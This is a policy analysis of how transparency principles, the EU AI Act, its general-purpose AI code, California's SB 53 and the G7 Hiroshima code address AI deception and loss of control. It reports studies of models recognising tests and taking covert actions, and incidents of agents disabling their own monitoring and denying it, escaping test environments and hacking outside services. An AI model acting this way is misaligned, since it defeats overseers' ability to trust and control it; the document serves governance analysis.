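CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the two organisations skip the final vote on a draft if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, which JTC 21 is to start work on immediately after publication. If the committee used this route for human oversight, a reviewer could point out in September 2026 that the draft did not work for a 400-step agent and still see it published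 unchanged. Firms would then build their products and paperwork around that first version, making a later correction more expensive. People outside the committee would also find it difficult to tell whether anyone had raised the problem. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

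## Transparency principles and AI systems that deceive

When the hiring agent in the earlier example writes that it rejected a candidate for lack of experience, its supervisor can either believe it or check the records. Human oversight depends on accurate information, which the early principle sets addressed under transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines, more often than any other principle.

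### What transparency meant in the early texts

The OECD's transparency principle applies to the people and organisations that build or run AI. Under the 2019 version, they should disclose the use of AI and explain its results to those affected, so that those people can challenge the results. Under the revised version (OECD, 2024), they should also disclose systems' capabilities and limitations, and the sources of their data. In both versions, the concern is that organisations have this information but will disclose too little of it.

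The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Under communication, they said that AI systems should not represent themselves to users as human. The experts had therefore considered systems that give a false impression, but only of what they are. The older *Principles of Robotics*, from the British research funder EPSRC, state that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users". This principle treats the designer as the deceiver and a different design as the remedy.

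This was a reasonable view of the AI of the time. A credit-scoring program produces a number and cannot lie about how it reached it, although the bank using the program can. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules around the world, identifies two main worries among governments: that dealing with AI increasingly resembles dealing with a person, and that people cannot see what lies behind its decisions. An agent that gives a clear but false account of its actions is a different problem, because its users know that it is AI and have been given an explanation.

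### Disclosure under the AI Act

Article 13, one of several articles in the AI Act that impose transparency duties, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. A provider that knew its agent sometimes misreported its actions would probably have to mention this as a limitation, but Article 13 does not require the provider to look for the problem.

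Article 50 is not limited to high-risk systems. Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. A chatbot could disclose that it is AI, as Article 50 requires, and still mislead its user about other matters.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on what the deployer knows. If the hiring agent misreported why it rejected a candidate, the company might unknowingly give that candidate a false explanation.

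The Act does treat AI systems as possible deceivers in Article 5, which bans AI that uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban is good evidence that the legislators could imagine a deceptive system. But it protects people from being pushed into harmful decisions, so it would rarely apply to a model that misleads its developer during a test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with model behaviour more directly.

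### "Honest" information in IEEE 7001

Standard 7001, which the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, released in 2021, was the most direct attempt to turn transparency into something an assessor could test. Winfield and colleagues, who worked on the draft, found that earlier principle sets, including those of the OECD and the EU's experts, each gave its own vague definition of transparency. They wrote a new one, in which transparency is the transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder". The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and meaningful to the recipient. They stress that "honest" rules out false or deceptive information.

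Unlike the OECD's version, this allows the system itself to be the source of the information and requires the information to be true. The drafters kept the popular heading but did not feel bound by anyone else's wording under it.

The requirements are less ambitious than the definition. The draft sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For a robot's users, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 an interactive simulation. At level 3 the robot must have a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it must answer "what would you do if…?" The final standard also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

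At every level, the assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present, so a robot with a working "why" function appears to reach level 3 for users. An assessor could object that a false explanation does not meet the standard's definition of transparency, but Winfield and colleagues describe no procedure for comparing the explanation with what caused the action.

The levels for accident investigators come closer to such a procedure. At level 2, the robot keeps a time-stamped log of its sensor inputs, the user's commands and its own movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. For an agent built on a language model, the level 2 log may be the most trustworthy part, because the software around the model can record each action without relying on the model's output to describe it. The reasons at level 4 would probably be text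 that the model wrote.

The drafters saw part of this difficulty. They discussed whether explanations were desirable at all, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and could introduce bias or error, but they were thinking of mistakes. In a worked example about a fictional robot teddy bear, "deception" means that a child comes to believe the bear cares about them, and the parents' manual explains how to minimise the risk. The group also decided not to consider long-term possibilities such as artificial general intelligence, reasoning that the IEEE could update the standard when necessary.

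### The ISO/IEC list of things to disclose

ISO and the IEC stayed closer to the OECD's idea of transparency. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 12792, describes transparency as the property that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". It refers to ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 terminology standard. The taxonomy sorts the information into context, system, model and dataset levels. The context level includes labour practices and environmental effects, and the system level includes intended purposes, limitations and logging.

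The taxonomy aims to provide a common vocabulary, so that a customer can judge whether a system suits its situation and an auditor can check whether it meets requirements. One section covers constraints on disclosure, which fits the older view that organisations hold information and may have reasons to withhold some of it. The section headings include validation, runtime measurements and the model's functional correctness, but none concerns whether a system reports truthfully about itself. An organisation that had run an honesty test could disclose the results under "functional limitations". CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) records that the taxonomy was published as a European standard in November 2025.

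| Text | What to disclose | To whom | Test of the system's own honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures | Deployers | None |
| AI Act, Article 50 | That a system is AI, or that content is synthetic | Users and the public | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements | The person affected | None |
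| IEEE 7001 | Manuals, explanations, logs, evidence of validation | Five groups, from users to lawyers | "Honest" is in the definition, but assessors check for features |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Facts about context, system, model and datasets | Whoever needs them | None among the headings |

### Evidence that models deceive and recognise tests

By 2025 researchers were measuring behaviour that these texts had not described. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better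 on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. The models tested are now old, and newer ones are probably no worse at this.

Deception is harder to measure when a model recognises that it is being tested, though recognising a test is not itself deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments to look for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about written rules against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%.

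The researchers could not rule out that part of this improvement came from models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction q of its tests. It takes covert actions at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it does not. The measured rate is

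m = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

If q is 80%, a is zero and b is 2%, then m is 0.4%. A model that also recognised real work as real would misbehave in use at five times the measured rate. These inputs are invented to match the study's final figure, and the true values could be much less worrying, but a tester who sees only the 0.4% cannot tell whether they are. More test runs would not help, whereas in the earlier failure-rate example they narrowed the bound.

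Companies now act on tests of this kind. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its actions. Reuters likewise attributed the decision to the model's failure to meet the company's own standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

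The evaluation of how a model reports its actions is close to the honesty test missing from the table, and a model's failure on it helped stop a flagship product. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had already described an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It also described what OpenAI calls "universal" monitoring of models' full records of work, including their written reasoning. But OpenAI set the standard itself and judged that the model had not met it. Another company could use an easier test, or none, and still follow every text in the table.

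Deception and evasion also occur outside tests. The Associated Press's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) covered six OpenAI reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models acting without authorisation or evading oversight. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) describes a new internal process for reporting such problems. In October, OpenAI disclosed two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI thought the behaviour might be benign over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

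### California's rule on models that deceive their developers

A year earlier, California had made some deception by models reportable. Under SB 53, whose definition of a model came from the OECD's definition of a system, developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

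*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, a death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

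These conditions exclude a lot of deception. The travel-cost agent's false report to its manager is not reportable under this clause, because the manager is a customer and not the developer. The agent that denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring comes closer to meeting the conditions, because it made a false statement and the monitoring was the developer's own. However, the denial came after the agent had weakened the monitoring, so one could argue that the agent did not use deception to subvert it. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the episode materially increased a catastrophic risk, and it could not explain why the agent had behaved that way.

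The findings about GPT-6.1 Astra would probably fall outside the clause too, to the extent that they came from evaluations designed to reveal such behaviour. This exclusion is reasonable because, without it, a developer that tested its models thoroughly would have more to report than one that hardly tested them, but it leaves out some of the best evidence about deception. The law's public transparency reports would not cover the findings either, because a developer publishes them when it deploys a model, and OpenAI cancelled Astra's release. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are confidential.

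SB 53 does not prescribe a test for deception either. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks from models that circumvent oversight when used internally. Developers must follow their frameworks, but whether they have done so can be disputed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. A few weeks earlier, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI had called for amendments to SB 53 to expand the law's safeguards.

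The public will learn little about individual incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. If it receives no reports of deception, readers won't know whether models behaved well, developers failed to notice deception, or incidents fell below the reporting threshold.

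Despite these limits, SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows that transparency can cover more than what organisations disclose. It addresses that older concern by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it also requires them to report some cases in which a model misleads them.

### Did the principle hide the problem?

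The case for blaming the principle rests mainly on ISO/IEC 12792. The standard adopts a definition in which people receive information about a system, and it gives a long list of information for organisations to provide. Someone working through that list could easily overlook that the system also provides information itself. The final draft dates from May 2025, when researchers had already reported deceptive behaviour in language models, so its drafters could have known about it. But the definition came directly from ISO's own terminology, which has only a weak link to the OECD principles. "Relevant information" is also broad enough to include the results of an honesty test, and there is no sign that anyone proposed such a test and had to drop it because it did not fit.

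The IEEE and California examples show more directly that the transparency heading could include rules about deception. The IEEE's drafters found the inherited definitions too vague, replaced them and added "honest". California's legislators put a deception clause in a law with transparency in its name. The more convincing reading is therefore that the principle was broad enough to cover deception, but its early users had no developed test for it. In 2019 they also had little reason to want one, since few systems wrote reports about their own work.

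A basic test for deception was within reach by 2021. An assessor could compare an agent's account of what it did with an independent log. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks, exceeds its permissions in 50 of them, and gives a false account of 10 of those 50. If its other reports are true, it misreports 1% of all its tasks but 20% of those in which it exceeded its permissions. A standard would have to specify which figure to use. A false account might also be an honest mistake, but the comparison does not require a theory of what the model intends. It also works on real tasks, so it does not depend on the model failing to recognise a test.

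The IEEE draft included both a function that explains an action, at level 3 for users, and a log, at level 2 for accident investigators. But the draft treats the needs of the five groups as independent, so a system can have both features without anyone having to check the explanations against the log. The gap came from how the drafters divided the standard, and they could close it without changing their definition of transparency. Comparing explanations with the log would catch an agent that lied about opening a mailbox, but not the hiring agent's false reason for a rejection, which a log of actions cannot disprove.

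## General-purpose AI models in EU law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes a provision, missing from the transparency standards, that developers should guard against models that mislead the people testing them. The AI Act at first had hardly any rules for general-purpose models because the Commission organised its 2021 proposal around each product's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular one.

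### Intended purpose and its limits

In EU product law, the manufacturer's stated purpose often decides which rules apply. A thermometer for taking a child's temperature is a medical device, and one for roasting meat is not, even if the sensors are identical. The European Commission took the same approach to AI. The opening article of its 2021 proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, sets out bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems and some transparency duties. A briefing for the European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the proposal as focused on specific uses of AI systems and the associated risks.

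This works well for the hiring agent. Its provider states in the instructions that the agent ranks job applicants, and hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties for high-risk systems apply. The developer of the language model inside the agent has stated no such purpose. The model can rank applicants, but it can also write poems and debug code.

Under the 2021 proposal, the firm selling the agent would have been responsible for all of it, including the quality of training data the firm had never seen. If tests showed that the model penalised gaps in employment, the firm could add a filter or switch to another model, but it probably could not retrain the original. The developer could retrain the model, but would have had no duties unless it sold a high-risk system itself.

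Relying on intended purpose spared developers from proving that every imaginable use was safe, and it let legislators concentrate on uses whose harms they understood. But it rests on the assumption that danger comes from the use, and a model that copies itself to an outside server is dangerous whatever purpose its provider has stated.

The proposal also contained a "single future-proof definition of AI", in the words of an official summary on the European Parliament's website. A broad definition could not solve this problem, because a general-purpose model could be part of an AI system without having a high-risk purpose.

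### How the legislators repaired the proposal

The member states' governments made the first attempt in the Council in November 2021. A compromise text by the Council of the EU (2021) added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems. It left these systems outside the Act by default and treated anyone who gave one a regulated purpose as its provider. This made clear who was responsible, but it put the whole compliance burden on the firm with less control over the model.

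The Council had changed its position by the time it adopted its negotiating text in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. General-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses would have to meet requirements like those for high-risk systems, and a later act would set the details. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, so whether they applied still depended on the purpose the provider stated.

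Parliament dropped that condition in its June 2023 text and imposed duties on "foundation models", its term for broadly capable models, regardless of their purpose. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks and achieve appropriate levels of safety, predictability and "corrigibility", roughly people's ability to correct a model. They would have had to involve independent experts in checking this, using methods such as model evaluation.

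Parliament also wanted an article listing six principles for all AI, taken from the 2019 ethics guidelines. Developers of foundation models would comply with the principles by meeting the new duties. Negotiators later dropped this article and kept only a recital about the guidelines, but Parliament had shown that the early principles could extend to models with no specific intended purpose.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models. The compromise reached that December kept binding duties but left much of their content to a code of practice. The resulting Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the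 Act a hybrid because it still mostly concerns product safety and standardisation.

### The computing threshold and systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and share information with the firms that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

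*Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

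Engineers often estimate training operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just short. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses the line, although its abilities would probably be much the same. SB 53, the Californian law, sets its threshold ten times higher.

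Training compute is a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model with good tools may do more harm than a larger one without them. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate further models, using criteria that include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of these articles, includes the recital on this power.

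The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, be able to spread widely through products built on the models, and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, rights or society. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes uncertainty part of the law, as a flexible category with uncertain limits, rather than resolving it. The same could be said of "robustness" in 2019, but for systemic risk the legislators arranged for someone to supply the details by May 2025.

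### The code's steps

The code came about ten weeks late, in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting and consulted companies, researchers and civil society. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for the most capable models and had dropped performance indicators. The final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments. A provider that signs it writes a general framework for managing systemic risk, then completes a series of steps before putting a model on the market.

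The provider first identifies the risks. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, and write scenarios for how each risk could occur.

The provider then evaluates the model. The results must be accurate in the test setting, indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible. Testers should be able to use the version with the fewest safeguards if they need it, and must try at least as hard as a plausible attacker to bring out the model's abilities. The code considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

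The code keeps the old idea that people can estimate risk. The provider must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but can give a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number that nobody can justify.

Next comes the decision whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin. The code gives no formula, but one way to apply it would be to keep a model in the lower tier only if

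s + u + e < T,

where s is the model's score, u the statistical uncertainty, e what better prompting or tools might add, and T the start of the higher tier. Suppose T is 50% of a set of hacking tasks and the model solves 84 out of 200, or 42%. The statistical uncertainty is about 7 points, which brings the total to 49%. If better tools could add another 5 points, it is 54%, and the provider should treat the model as belonging to the higher tier. But the provider chooses T and e itself, and only has to justify them.

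If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead. It can restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and then assess the risk again. Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring outputs and opening access gradually. The security requirements are more concrete. At a minimum, the provider must defend the model against outside attackers comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must also guard against insiders, which can include the model itself, because it might copy its own parameters out of storage.

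Finally, the provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Providers must usually update the report every six months for their most capable models. They must also report incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

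### Autonomy, deception and loss of control

The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include self-replication, deception and resistance to having its goals changed. Two lists suggest where a provider should look for this and other systemic risks:

- abilities, such as operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools, deceiving people, recognising an evaluation and evading oversight
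- tendencies, or "propensities", such as departing from what people intend, colluding with other AI systems, seeking power and "lawlessness", meaning disregard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers therefore have to examine more than a model's capabilities. But they only have to take the lists into account, not test each item separately. The travel-cost agent's entry into the mailbox would fit "lawlessness", and its false report to the manager would fit "deception". Neither incident would matter under the code unless it suggested that the underlying model might contribute to a risk on a much larger scale.

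Deception means behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. The definition doesn't require proof of intent, and it explicitly includes a model that detects a test and underperforms. Providers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise such behaviour during evaluations. They must also show that their results are evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. A provider relying on a figure like the earlier 0.4% for covert actions would have to address the possibility that the model had recognised the tests, although the code doesn't specify how.

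The chapter covers models, not systems, but it is still relevant to agents because providers must consider the software and tools that people are likely to connect to the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which analyses how well the chapter works for agents, notes that providers must test models' capabilities in practice, including when the models are integrated into larger systems. Afterwards, providers must monitor the model inside their own products, but they will find it harder to learn what it does in agents built by other companies.

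### Who supplied the evaluation duties

The chapter cites the AI Act throughout but doesn't mention the 2019 ethics guidelines or the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its list of four risks that providers must assess does refer to "international approaches". The Act's recital on systemic risk also refers to them, and much of the recital's own list closely follows the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. Any other links to earlier principles have to be inferred by comparing the texts.

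At Seoul, the companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model. They also promised to assign responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved. The EU code has counterparts to all of these commitments.

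The thresholds predated the Seoul summit. Anthropic published a policy based on them in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a framework that tracked four risks very close to the EU's four: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Microsoft's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, ties security measures to a model's risk score before safeguards are applied.

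| Element | EU guidelines, 2019 | Company frameworks, from 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | None, though red teaming is an option | Central | Risk assessment before release | Required |
| Thresholds | None | Set by the company | Set by the company | Set by the company, with reasons and a margin |
| When to stop | No ethically acceptable trade-off | Threshold reached without adequate safeguards | Risk still above the threshold | Risk not acceptable |
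| Outside evaluators | Independent audits for some systems | Varies | "As appropriate" | Required, with exceptions |
| Report to a regulator | None | None | None, but some sharing with governments | Required |

The tiers and the link between a test result and a decision most likely came from the company frameworks. This approach became a shared commitment at Seoul, which made it easier to write into a European code. The legal duty to evaluate has a different origin, since Parliament had proposed model evaluation with independent experts in June 2023, before either company published its framework.

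The guidelines contributed much less. They suggested red teaming and rewards for people who find flaws, but both were already common in computer security. They did not include the concept of a dangerous capability. An expert in 2025 could have derived some of the code from the guidelines' phrase "technical robustness and safety", but there is no sign that anyone did.

The code also departs from the companies' own policies in places. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, and three months later the code made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must assess. Its requirements for external evaluation and reports to a regulator go well beyond what the companies had promised.

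### The code in use

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Most leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the code.

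On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small number for checking claims by some of the world's richest companies.

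The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters in some other way. The voluntary code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly firms not already in informal contact with the Office.

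Two incidents in the summer led to harder cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent them formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November the Commission asked for more, including information on reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The code already listed one such change, a model's written reasoning becoming less legible to people, as an example of what providers should report.

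By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg's sources, though officially it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have doubted that the Act extends that far. The code explicitly covers development before release, so the two companies may have promised more than the AI Office can enforce.

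Incident reporting has a similar weakness. In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a repository of software for programmers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed it had received no formal incident report, and that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. But it gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by harm such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI could argue that an attack without such harm need not be reported.

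Even a complete report may be hard to assess. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' biological evaluations are difficult to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. An open letter summarised by Uuk criticises the fact that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

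The European Commission has begun to fill in some details. It has held a workshop on what qualifies someone as an independent evaluator, which is the subject of its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a checklist for assigning responsibility within a company.

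### Whether standards will replace the code

The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, as *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* shows, and lets providers rely on a code until one exists. The standards now in development concern high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so no harmonised standard is about to replace the code.

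According to the Commission's FAQ, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, although *Regulating AI Agents* states that following the code does too. The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In a dispute, a provider that follows every step of the code might still have to defend its tiers to the AI Office.

A standard would give providers more certainty, but one probably won't be ready soon. The experts wrote the code in about ten months, while CEN and CENELEC took more than three years from the Commission's request to publish their first standard for the Act. Testing methods are also changing quickly, so it is reasonable to keep the requirements in a document that is easier to revise.

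### Constraint or adaptability

More than four years passed between the Commission's proposal and the code. The drafters wanted to cover models that could do almost anything, but they could not do so using the concept of intended purpose, so they wrote a separate chapter for these models. Showing lock-in requires this kind of evidence, but here the concept came from product-safety law and was far older than any set of AI principles. The 2019 guidelines had no such limit, and Parliament was able to apply them directly to foundation models.

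Because the Act was still a draft, legislators could add a chapter on general-purpose models without disrupting firms that had already built their compliance around the earlier text. They made smaller changes in the 2026 amendments, which clarified the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models and gave it responsibility for some systems built on them, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Four years is slow compared with the pace of AI, but fairly quick for a European law that had to change its basic approach halfway through.

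The new chapter still follows product safety law in part, because many of its duties depend on a provider placing a model on the market. That condition suits a product like a toaster, since a prototype in a laboratory can hardly hurt anyone outside it. But an AI system can cause harm outside the laboratory before it reaches the market, as happened when an agent that was still in testing hacked Hugging Face.

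## The G7 Hiroshima code and its reporting framework

Nearly two years before the EU's code of practice, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code for many of the same companies. The G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, started work on advanced AI in 2023 under Japan's presidency, through the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October 2023, its leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct, and promised to keep both up to date (G7, 2023). The code covers development as well as release, so it applies to an AI agent that escapes during testing, which the AI Act may not cover.

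The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is based on the guiding principles and sets out eleven actions. The G7 describes it as a "living document to build on the existing OECD AI Principles". This description is good evidence that the drafters borrowed from the OECD, and some of the code's wording supports it. Under the first action, developers should ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks" and enable traceability "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions". Both phrases closely follow the OECD's 2019 safety principle.

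### What the G7 added

The code is narrower than the OECD principles because it covers only organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Several of its actions turn an OECD principle into more specific tasks. For transparency, developers should publish a report on every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations and red-teaming results. For security, they should protect model weights (the trained parameters) and guard against insider threats. The code also asks companies to help write technical standards, which the OECD had asked governments to promote. Another action, labelling AI-generated content, has no close counterpart in the 2019 principles.

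The biggest addition is a list of risks that developers should consider when they test. It includes:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models "making copies of themselves", or training other models
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

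A model that copied itself to an outside server might keep running after its developer shut down the original. A model that trains others could pass its faults to models that nobody has tested yet. Neither risk requires a user to misuse the model, so the list goes beyond the OECD's "foreseeable use or misuse".

The commitment is weak. Developers promise only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". The code doesn't define self-replication, so a tester would have to decide whether it counts if an engineer told the model to copy its files, or if the model made a copy but had no computer to run it on. The code also doesn't mention deception by models. The closest passage concerns "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards", but "AI actors" is the OECD's term for people and organisations, not for AI systems.

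Most of the list did not come from the OECD. Inflection AI, a company that supported the code, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on commitments AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Those commitments already mentioned models that "self-replicate", along with weapons, cyberattacks and the control of physical systems.

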